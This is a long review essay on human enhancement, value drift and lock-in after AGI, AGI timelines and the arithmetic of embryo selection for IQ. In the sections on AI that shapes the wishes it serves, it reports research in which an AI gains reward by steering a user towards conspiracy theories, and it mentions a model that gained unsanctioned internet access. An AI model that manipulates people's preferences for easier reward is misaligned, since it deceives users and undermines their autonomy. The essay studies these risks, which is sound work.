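Davies responds to the danger of endless improvement by comparing enhancement to a beach that gets slightly better the further people walk. Some walkers might never sit down, but most would eventually decide that one spot was good enough, even if the choice was somewhat arbitrary. If people need a settled period in life, it could come after some enhancement as well as before. This reply is reasonable for a person choosing alone, but it is less reassuring for people who have to compete for jobs with others who keep enhancing themselves.

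### Choosing by values that the choice will alter

Blackford thinks Agar's case gets most of its force from a general problem about choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes the standards they judge it by. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience must choose between satisfying their present preferences and satisfying their future ones.

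People make choices of this kind all the time, for example when they have children or join the army. Blackford thinks they do so because their present values already include some openness to having different ones. He sees no sign that all humans want to keep their present values, or even to remain human. Dissatisfaction with human limits may be part of human nature.

Radical enhancement differs from parenthood because nobody has yet been through it. Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to become a doctor and has met doctors, so she has some idea of how her priorities will change. An adventurer, such as a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself", has no particular outcome in mind. The first radically enhanced people would be adventurers, and Blackford thinks this is a reason to hesitate. He would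 approach radical enhancement in moderate steps, so that people could stop and reassess after each one.

Whole societies face the same difficulty, usually with less guidance. Blackford notes that earlier generations might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that anti-Communists and southern segregationists in the 1950s and 1960s also thought the changes they resisted threatened their fundamental values, and it raises the possibility that Agar is in a similar position. The comparison shows that feeling threatened is poor evidence that a change is bad. It doesn't show that radical enhancement would be good, and the cases also differ because a segregationist could often have learned from other societies what integration was like.

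Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, turns Agar's acceptance of moderate enhancement into a route to radical enhancement. Each generation would make a modest improvement, and the next would add another once the first seemed normal. To prevent a sudden break in anyone's life, Brennan adds that every new enhancement should be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, measured from the age of two, and that some should happen before birth or in early childhood. If each generation had an average IQ 15 points above its parents', the average would rise from 100 to 205 in seven generations, or 175 years at 25 years per generation.

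Under this plan, nobody would become bored by their own marriage, because the change would happen between generations rather than within a lifetime. But the standards of the seventh generation might still be as foreign to the first as those of Agar's radically enhanced adult, and a person in the first generation who cares about the distant future could object to that too. Davies describes a young couple in love who enter politics and years later have a marriage of convenience that neither regrets. He thinks that if they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reason to resist it from the start, however gradual it was. Agar is more lenient, and speaks fairly approvingly of gradual progress that would let people go on relating to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens.

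### More power, with the same motives

For most of their history, humans lived in groups where everyone knew everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think that human moral psychology is still adapted to those conditions. People care mainly about themselves, those close to them and the near future, and their sense of justice is largely limited to their own group. But since the middle of the twentieth century, a few states have been able to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons, and this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do comparable damage with biological weapons or other technologies.

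They add that harming people is generally easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions at once, so removing any one of them is enough to end it. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, whereas releasing the virus at the world's major airports would take much less time and less medical knowledge.

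Cognitive enhancement might make this worse even if it changed nobody's motives. Suppose that one person in 100 million wants to kill on a vast scale, which is 80 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in a thousand could make a suitable weapon, and ability is unrelated to malice, the chance that at least one of the 80 could make it is about 8%. If enhancement gave that ability to one person in ten, about eight of the 80 would have it.

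Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement. They think biomedical methods could work because altruism and the sense of justice partly depend on biology. They infer this biological basis from similarities between identical twins and from differences in empathy between women and men. The sex differences are rather indirect evidence, since girls and boys are also brought up differently.

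Critics often take Persson and Savulescu to oppose cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that such a delay would also hold back moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had already rejected that reading of their view in 2011, saying that they wanted both kinds of enhancement and that cleverer scientists might be needed to find the moral treatments in time.

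If the choice is left to them, though, people may take only cognitive enhancements. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* cites a survey on enhancing nineteen traits, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. This would fit Agar's view that people guard what they regard as central to themselves. If people acted on these preferences, the result would be what Persson and Savulescu fear, cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement.

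*Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, raises a practical objection. If people are morally deficient, the policies they design for moral enhancement will reflect their deficiencies, and enhancing people before the policies are settled would be reckless. The objection is weaker if people's main problem is motivation rather than judgment. A smoker who knows he should quit can sensibly ask a friend to hide his cigarettes. But a government that designed a treatment to reduce hostility towards outsiders might well exempt its own army from it.

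### Whether partial people could adopt longtermism

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) apply the same argument to William MacAskill, who holds that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill is hopeful partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but answer that disasters can happen without anyone wanting them. Harm is easy to cause, and people cause it by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing smaller benefits for themselves and their families.

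If longtermist values became locked in, as early Christian attitudes to infanticide did for over a thousand years, the future would look much better. Persson and Savulescu doubt this will happen while people remain partial, because longtermism would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and people find it hard to care about generations they will never meet. Even MacAskill, who is unusually well informed and committed, says he took a long time to accept longtermism. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement is necessary, and that cognitive enhancement may be too, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions.

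Their argument works best for values that spread by persuasion. Lock-in requires only that the powerful share the values, so a small group with AGI might impose longtermism on a population that cared little about it. Partiality would then matter differently, because people able to lock something in would be tempted to favour themselves.

### Whether better reasoning makes better people

The philosopher John Harris thinks the best way to improve people's conduct is to improve their thinking. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) argues that attempts to enhance particular moral emotions are unlikely to succeed, and favours methods that improve a wide range of mental abilities. *Normal Human Variation* quotes Harris and his co-author Sarah Chan, who consider education, the influence of parents and peers, example and moral reasoning the most reliable methods available. They would welcome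 pills that worked better, but early experiments with an antidepressant didn't convince them.

Racism is Harris's main example. It rests partly on false beliefs, and he thinks education has already reduced virulent racism to a minority of the world's population. Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but say that a person can learn that racism is false and still react to strangers with suspicion. They cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that such hostility can return violently.

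Harris and his opponents disagree most clearly about the gap between knowing what is right and doing it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe someone who believes they ought to help the global poor but feels too little sympathy to give up their own comforts. More intelligence wouldn't obviously help, because this person already has the right belief. Some psychopaths may know what they ought to do and feel no sympathy at all. Harris compares weakness of will to a need for "stiffening the sinews", which Persson and Savulescu reasonably read as another name for stronger motivation.

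Persson and Savulescu quote Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars killed about 100 million people, whereas two billion would have died at the rate typical of tribal societies. Their point is that modern weapons make each remaining war more dangerous. But a twentyfold difference among people with nearly the same genes suggests that institutions and education can greatly reduce violence without biomedical help. This supports Harris, though it doesn't show that higher intelligence caused the difference.

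Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, makes a better objection to the argument from catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu first called for moral enhancement strong enough to ensure that no one would use weapons of mass destruction, and said it should be compulsory if safe. Later they wrote mostly of improving motivation, which would not ensure this. In the calculation above, where enhancement left about eight malicious people able to make a weapon, a treatment that removed 90% of would-be killers would reduce the expected number to 0.8, but the chance that at least one remained would still be about 55%.

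Persson and Savulescu have also imagined a computer, the God Machine, that would read everyone's thoughts and change the mind of anyone about to decide on murder, torture or rape. They don't count it as moral enhancement, because it would block certain acts without improving anyone's motives. Harris thinks being good means choosing for reasons, so preventing the choice wouldn't make anyone better. He also doubts that anyone could trust such a machine, which might, for example, reason that sight leads people into temptation and make all future children blind.

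### How Agar and his opposites could both be right

Agar's argument depends on motivation changing as cognition improves. Otherwise, the enhanced woman would still enjoy evenings with her husband. Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on motivation staying much the same, because a separate moral treatment would be less urgent if higher intelligence made people care less about their own side and more about strangers. The two predictions conflict if they are taken as claims about motivation in general.

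Agar's view and Persson and Savulescu's are compatible if they concern different levels of motivation. Agar mostly expects personal values to change, such as which books, projects and people someone finds worth their time. Persson and Savulescu are concerned with the drives beneath these, including attachment to family, suspicion of outsiders and limited sympathy. A woman who became vastly more intelligent might leave her husband, lose touch with her friends and give up her career for a subject that no unenhanced person could follow, which would fit Agar's prediction. She might then fall in love with a colleague as clever as herself, want his admiration, put their children ahead of everyone else's and help her country build weapons against a rival, because the drives that Persson and Savulescu describe would remain.

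For both to be right, the enhancement would have to change what someone understands and enjoys while leaving the brain's emotional systems mostly unchanged. A real treatment might not be so selective. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that cognitive and moral enhancement are not fully separable even as aims, because thinking well requires certain moral goods. If so, a good cognitive enhancement would bring some moral improvement, and Persson and Savulescu would have less to fear.

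Harris's claim applies mainly to personal values and social norms. Reasoning can lead someone to conclude that a distant famine matters as much as a local one, and it can change what a society condemns. It may not give anyone more sympathy, but it can help people make better use of the sympathy they have. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that people too often direct their sympathy to suffering they can see. Better reasoning could therefore improve conduct somewhat even if people's drives stayed the same.

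The distinction also makes Agar's comparison with pod people look exaggerated. Pod people have lost their emotions, so their drives have changed, whereas an enhanced chess player who is bored by chess has lost only an interest. Moral enhancement fits the comparison better, since it would change drives on purpose. Persson and Savulescu accept that it would weaken family ties insofar as they lead to nepotism or unfair favouritism. But preferring one's own partner to a more impressive stranger is also a kind of partiality, and Davies wants to protect that preference most. Harris doubts that any treatment could weaken bad attachments without also weakening good ones. If he is right, a drug that made people fairer to strangers might also make them more willing to replace an old friend with a better one.

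## The view that AGI would make human motivation itself editable

Garfinkel's argument assumes that biology will keep human drives roughly the same. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, thinks this will hold only until AI becomes good at biology. He expects AGI to come before enhancement and soon give people the means to change what they want. In his post *What's your P(WEIRD)?*, he asks readers how likely they think it is that humanity successfully aligns superintelligence but still loses everything it now cares about, by gradually editing itself into something unrecognisable.

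### From superintelligence to editable drives

Dearnaley expects new technology to make human values easy to change within a few decades of superintelligence. This would apply to both the genetic part of those values, which is now nearly constant and nearly the same in everyone, and the cultural part, which varies more and changes slowly. He therefore doubts that what people want will stay much the same. He says people who expect aligned superintelligence to bring utopia assume that it will, and also assume that superintelligence will be better than people at getting people what they want.

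Persuasion would come first, because a superintelligence could tailor media and conversation to each person as soon as it existed. Drugs would follow. Ozempic weakens hunger, and Dearnaley expects that every human drive will have one drug that weakens it and another that strengthens it. Neuroscience might go further. Many people have a small group of neurons that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and a surgeon could make someone a devoted fan of the bridge by rewiring those neurons slightly. Implants, virtual reality and inventions nobody has thought of yet would provide more methods. Unlike most of these methods, gene editing makes changes that parents can pass on to their children.

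Replying to a doubtful reader, Dearnaley argued that values would keep changing even after people had sorted out the inconsistencies in their morality, because values often change for no better reason than fashion. Genes now pull people back afterwards, as in the random-walk model. He imagines a society that becomes obsessed with blue cheese. Today many children would hate the taste and the fashion would pass, but with gene editing parents could give their children an inborn love of it, which would last until somebody overwrote it. The same could happen to sexual fidelity or to how widely people's sympathy extends. Nothing in nature would undo these changes. Gene editing could, but somebody would have to want them undone, and an edit to motivation may remove that wish.

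William MacAskill's Forethought essay assumes the same order. In a summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years.

### An AI that shapes the wishes it serves

Dearnaley considers an AI whose goal is roughly to improve the world according to human values, whatever those turn out to be, and that studies people to learn them. He compares this to fixing a weather vane to the front of a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points, even though the car's own movement turns the vane. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the general problem performative target shift, meaning that an AI's actions may change the values by which people later judge it.

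Alignment researchers often argue that an intelligent agent will protect its goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Dearnaley pointed out in an earlier post that this wouldn't protect human values from an AI whose goal is to give people whatever they want, because that goal stays the same when their wants change. Similarly, someone who wants to wear the latest fashions doesn't object to buying new clothes. The AI might even achieve its goal better by steering people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

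*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this incentive can arise without malice. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them would get a positive total by showing him three or more. An AI that uses only his original ratings wouldn't show him any. But if Bob had already been a believer when that AI learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind.

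Dearnaley thinks that even a superintelligence probably couldn't solve this problem by working out what people would want if it weren't influencing them. AI would have built much of the society those people lived in, and nobody can say what they would want in the same society without it.

### Where the loop could lead

When two complicated things keep influencing each other, the system they form can behave in many ways. Values might stay stable, either because people freeze them or because they change only when circumstances do. They might move further and further in one direction, as when people compete to be holier than their neighbours. They might go in and out of fashion, or vary unpredictably within limits, as weather does within a climate. Dearnaley suspects they would follow a random walk in a space of roughly a billion dimensions, because values can differ in so many details.

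The number of dimensions affects whether lost values would return. A random walker on a line or a flat grid is certain to come back to the start eventually. On a three-dimensional grid the chance is about 34%, and on a grid with a billion dimensions it is about one in two billion. A civilisation with nothing to pull it back would almost never return to its old values. Dearnaley would worry less if humans were spreading to other stars, since different branches might each preserve something valuable, but he expects people to edit themselves much faster than they can colonise space.

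He puts the chance of this weird outcome at roughly 50%. No calculation supports the figure, and his comparisons with weather and pendulums show only that many outcomes are possible.

Researchers who have modelled simpler versions of the loop tend to find values that change too little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant pictures its user's values as a moving average of what they have been, and pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. Circumstances pull the user with strength w towards whatever values suit them. If the suitable values move at a steady speed v and the assistant updates its picture at a rate λ, the user trails behind by

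(α + λ)v / (λw).

With the model's standard settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the gap is 40v, twice what it would be if the assistant had no influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the gap to 120v. If α stays at 0.1 and the assistant learns five times as fast, the gap shrinks to 24v. In these basic equations, the user lags behind but catches up completely if circumstances stop changing, whereas Tomašev and colleagues describe the danger as value lock-in.

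The model also assumes that circumstances keep favoring some values over others, and Dearnaley expects technology to remove much of that pressure. If w is zero and the user's values also change at random, the model produces a random walk. The assistant shortens its long-run steps to λ/(α + λ) of their original size. If α equals λ, the steps are half as long and values take four times as long to drift a given distance, but the drift still has no limit. Dearnaley likewise says that proposals to have AI follow a long-run average of human values would delay the drift without limiting it.

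*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a single AI that learns from all its users and advises all of them. Users treat its advice as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own opinions twice. In the model, the group becomes permanently confident in a false belief if the number of users times the AI's trust in each user times each user's trust in the AI is greater than one. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

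Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a dataset of 837,989 real conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards when new versions of the models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. It is somewhat more consistent with a loop that narrows values than with one that scatters them, though none of these users could edit their drives.

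### Editing out psychopathy

Dearnaley's earlier post considers a change that nearly everyone would welcome. Suppose, as some psychologists believe, that psychopathy is mostly genetic and affects 2–4% of people, and that doctors can edit the relevant variants in a newborn. Many psychopaths would object because they regard having no conscience as an advantage. They also wouldn't want everyone else to become like them, since they do best among trusting people, so there is little room for compromise. An AI that combined everyone's wishes would find about 97% of people in favour of the edit, many of them strongly, and Dearnaley predicts that it would humanely remove psychopathy over a few generations.

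He would approve but feel uneasy, because this would permanently change human nature. It would also change the values the AI serves, since the people who had disagreed would no longer exist when the AI next assessed what humans value.

People might next remove the tendency to see wartime enemies as less than human. A country that removed it entirely might lose the next war to one that kept it. Dearnaley therefore imagines an edit that lets people dehumanise only those who have dehumanised others first, which would also be hard to vote against.

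He sees no obvious reason why the process should stop there. Suppose every generation finds its own least empathetic 3% as alarming as people today find psychopaths, and votes 97 to 3 to edit such people out. After 23 rounds, half of today's range of people would be gone, and after 76 rounds nine-tenths would. Most of those who voted for the first edit would by then count as having a disorder. The last generation might think it monstrous to love one's own child more than a stranger's. It would be grateful for every edit, including those that would have horrified the first voters.

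This series goes in one direction, but Dearnaley expects the direction to keep changing, so the first voters couldn't tell what they were starting. They might also struggle to say which vote went too far, just as nobody can say which grain of sand must be removed before a heap stops being a heap. He allows that people might fix a few traits that suit them badly to technological life and then stop, which is one reason his estimate isn't higher.

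### How the same tools could hold values still

MacAskill's Forethought essay is mostly about the opposite danger, that people who can choose their preferences can also choose to keep them. Medicine that ended ageing would let biological rulers, as well as digital ones, hold power indefinitely. MacAskill thinks most beings created after AGI will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody chose, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose people's preferences could make them sincerely support him, so he would have little need for secret police.

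Designed children could lock in a society's morals even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend on a similar replacement of generations. If so, parents who made sure their children agreed with them would end it.

He expects strong self-modification to be easiest for digital people, whose preferences would be stored as code, but thinks neuroscience might eventually make it possible for everyone else. Fanatics might use it to prove their loyalty. Ordinary people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to tolerate racist or communist views.

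Someone whose desires have been edited can still edit them again, unless the edit also changes their attitude to editing. An unshakeable faith would do this if it included the wish to keep that faith. Values become more likely to freeze over a long period, because an edit that nobody will ever want to reverse needs to happen only once. If a civilisation had a 2% chance of making such an edit in each generation, the chance that its values were still free to change would fall to about half after 34 generations and to a tenth after 114. Dearnaley also expects a random walk to end in frozen values eventually, so he and MacAskill may be describing earlier and later stages of the same process.

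They disagree more about whether frozen values would last. Dearnaley thinks a morality fixed in the early twenty-first century would eventually break down as technology changed the society around it. Forethought's essay replies that invention may come to an end, and that rulers can build up their security gradually, using ten safe years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. A reader of the Forethought summary objected, much as Hanson does, that immortal rivals with conflicting values would still compete, so natural selection would continue. MacAskill's essay partly answers this by suggesting that rivals could share space indefinitely if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, though nobody knows whether it will be.

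### Whether an aligned superintelligence would prevent it

Several of Dearnaley's readers thought he had underestimated the AI. One argued that a superintelligence would know that people don't understand their own wishes in any detail, so it wouldn't just go along with whatever they said at each moment. Dearnaley replied that he had assumed an AI that studies human values very thoroughly, but that its research would have to include recent changes in those values, or it would be like a company still selling the styles of fifty years ago.

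Another reader asked whether a superintelligence that foresaw a worthless future would let it happen. The reader suggested that it could at least cure many diseases, set up a system to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, and turn itself off. Dearnaley answers that at every step the AI serves the people alive at the time. An AI that serves the tenth generation therefore has no reason to prefer the first generation's opinions.

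This answer works for the tenth generation's AI but not for the first's. People alive now have wishes about the distant future as well as the next step, and Dearnaley thinks most of them would reject the eventual result. An AI aligned to those wishes would warn them, or act, before the process had gone far. His scenario requires an AI that agrees to each collective decision and then realigns itself to the slightly changed people who made it, which he thinks may well be the default design. He also accepts that people could probably solve the problem if they thought about it before aligning a superintelligence, and that the AI might point out the mistake.

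An AI that could foresee how people's preferences would change still wouldn't know whose wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, including serving their present, original or final preferences. Each either gives the AI a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or makes it extremely cautious. The most careful rule lets an AI act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as satisfied as without the AI, which in many cases leaves it nothing to do. They assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so greater intelligence wouldn't remove the difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that an AI has to understand why someone's moral preferences changed before it can tell whether to follow the new ones.

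The readers are therefore right that human values needn't drift blindly under an aligned superintelligence. But to prevent the drift, the superintelligence would have to put one generation's wishes ahead of later generations', which is at least a mild form of lock-in.

Dearnaley's tentative proposal does this through biology. The AI would serve people's values as they change, but it would count inherited changes only if the altered humans could still have competed successfully as Stone Age hunter-gatherers, and it would ignore changes made by implants. This sometimes gives strange results. The edit against dehumanising enemies would count, because he thinks people who had it could compete successfully with people who didn't. Removing psychopathy wouldn't count, because psychopathy could evolve again, so the AI would have to keep considering what the missing psychopaths would have wanted.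 He recognises that any lasting rule of this kind gives the people who write it a veto over their descendants.

### Whether only beliefs about means should change

The reader who suggested that the AI turn itself off also rejects Dearnaley's whole account of changing values. They distinguish terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are means to something else, and argue that new facts should change only the instrumental ones. For example, someone might want all humans to flourish but believe that one race is subhuman. If they meet members of that race and discover their mistake, they will care about more people, but their basic aim will be the same. The reader thinks a rational agent has no reason to change its terminal values, so an aligned superintelligence should lock them in immediately, and expects that it would.

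Dearnaley answered that people can't sort their values so neatly. Evolution made thirst feel like an end in itself, although its function is to keep people alive, and he would happily give it up if he could stay healthy without it. People already pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic to weaken one of their own drives. Many religious people also want to become better believers, which means they want to change their own goals. The reader wasn't persuaded, arguing that people drink to end an unpleasant feeling and that Ozempic users give up some pleasure now for a better life later. The reader thought people could find a terminal value just by asking why they want something until they have no further answer.

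The reader's position is fairly strong as advice but much weaker as a prediction. People who change their deepest aims at random will usually serve those aims worse. The Ozempic example is consistent with this, because its users may be pursuing a goal they always had. But people will edit their drives to serve aims they already have, and the altered drives will then influence what they, or their children, come to want for its own sake.

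Lock-in would also require somebody to list humanity's terminal values, and different people, asked repeatedly why they want things, would produce different lists. Hanson's example of the song raises the same difficulty, since someone might love the song for itself or only as one piece of music among many. Any mistake in the list would become permanent, and a list written in 1700 might well have included obedience to the king.

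## Which technology would arrive first

AGI will very probably arrive before any enhancement strong enough to produce people smarter than today's best scientists. Dearnaley and MacAskill assume this order, and most of the evidence supports it. Weak enhancements are already sold, but the most promising strong methods work on embryos, which take about 20 years to become adults who can do research or run a company.

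### How close AI is to AGI

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Progress in mathematics has been faster still. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

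Ordinary office work has been harder for AI in some ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. If AGI must be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, these models fall short, but the gap has been shrinking quickly.

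Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The survey is now old, and its standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Beren Millidge wrote in 2025 that AGI by 2035 was already a long timeline. MacAskill is more cautious, and estimates a chance of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion will happen within ten years.

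### What could delay AGI

AI companies have sometimes stopped work on their own models, but only briefly. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a later pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

Governments could impose longer delays. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major US congressional proposals, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

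AI companies might also run short of money. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and AI-related shares had already fallen sharply that autumn. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, progress would probably slow, although companies could keep using the computers they already had.

Any of these could postpone AGI by months or years. To let strong enhancement arrive first, they would have to postpone it by decades.

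### What parents can already buy

Several companies now score embryos for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics offers to screen them for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits including height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. A competitor, Herasight, offers to predict height, longevity and IQ, as Stein reported in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Both companies only rank embryos that a couple already has from in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

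The market for embryo screening is small. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the price of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. It cites an estimate that hundreds of children born from screened embryos were alive in 2025, the oldest a little over five. Many of their parents were mainly trying to avoid disease.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics launched a new set of models for scoring embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, according to the company's whitepaper, the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos would differ by an expected 14.3 IQ points. The more useful figure is the expected gain over an average embryo, about 7 points, or half that gap, because parents without scores would on average get an average embryo. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that such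 an estimate doesn't prove a real benefit.

A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The main American professional body for fertility doctors had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use this kind of screening.

### How much selection can raise IQ

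The gain depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts the trait:

expected gain = i(n) × r × 15/√2 IQ points.

Here i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, r is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The √2 is there because the embryos are siblings. Only about half of the variance in a polygenic score lies within families, so siblings' scores vary less than strangers' scores.

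For ten embryos, i(n) is about 1.54. A score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ has r² = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.32. The expected gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 points.

Screening more embryos would help surprisingly little. With the same score, a hundred embryos would give about 8 points and a thousand about 11, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a rougher approximation and estimated that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. A better score would help more. The gain is proportional to r, so a score that explained four times as much of the variation would double the gain.

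Published estimates for ten embryos differ mostly because they assume scores that predict IQ with different accuracy. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, by Shulman and Bostrom (2014), assumed in effect that the score would capture half of the variation in IQ. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used an estimate that common genetic variants explain at least a third. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical newsletter post by a geneticist, based its upper limit on comparisons between siblings, which exclude family-environment effects that can make a score look more accurate than it is.

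| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, near-perfect score | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, limit for common variants | 33% | 9 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper limit | 14% | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 4.3% | 3 points |
| Nucleus, score sold in 2026 | 19% | 7 points |

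The 19% for Nucleus's score and the sceptic's upper limit of 14% measure different things. The 14% is for results on the tests people actually took, while the 19% is for the ability behind the test, after Nucleus corrected for the noise in a short quiz. Two attempts at that quiz by the same person correlate at only about 0.6, so the same correction would raise the limit to about 23% (14% divided by 0.6), which is above Nucleus's figure. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's own estimate of a six-point gain from five embryos, which would require a somewhat better score than Nucleus's.

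Even a fairly good genetic score is a weak predictor of one child's intelligence. If a score explains 19% of the differences between siblings, the sibling with the higher score will be the cleverer one about 64% of the time. Karavani and colleagues calculated that if parents of average IQ chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a score that explains 15% of the variation, the child's expected IQ would be 106, with a likely range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below 100. They also found that in real families with many grown-up children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

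IVF also reduces the gain, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second best may fail to implant. When Gwern included such losses, the score available in 2016 gave a gain of less than one point.

The effect on a whole society would be tiny. If clinics screened 100,000 births a year and each child gained 7 points, the average IQ of the world's roughly 130 million babies born each year would rise by about 0.005 points. Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose, and at that level the average would rise by 0.7 points. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected embryo selection by itself to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Embryo selection is therefore unlikely to be the technology that changes human values, even though it is already available.

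### Making eggs and editing embryos

Stronger enhancement would need many more embryos, more rounds of selection or direct changes to DNA. The first two depend on turning ordinary cells into eggs and sperm. City News Service describes an attempt by Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make human eggs from blood cells. Scientists have already made working mouse eggs and sperm from other cells.

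In September 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% grew for six days, to the stage at which clinics normally transfer an embryo, but these embryos had chromosome abnormalities. The researchers thought that a clinical trial was at least a decade away.

If laboratories could reliably make eggs and sperm from cells, they could try iterated embryo selection. They would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these, and select again. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* explains that this compresses many human generations into a fraction of one. Ten generations of ordinary reproduction take about 250 years. Ten rounds of selection that each added 5 points would add 50 points, if useful variation didn't run out.

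Eggs and sperm made from stem cells have seemed close for some time. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the technology was making rapid progress. Gwern's analysis, based on the science of 2016 and 2017, mentions researchers who hoped to offer such eggs to infertile couples in another five or ten years. No clinic offers them yet. The median forecaster on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected the first live birth by 2033, according to the EA Forum page.

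Editing avoids the need for huge numbers of embryos, but companies are working on disease rather than intelligence. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests whether its gene editors can correct inherited defects in stem cells taken from donated embryos. The company says it does only research and will concentrate on severe inherited diseases. Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first edited babies in 2018, spent three years in prison.

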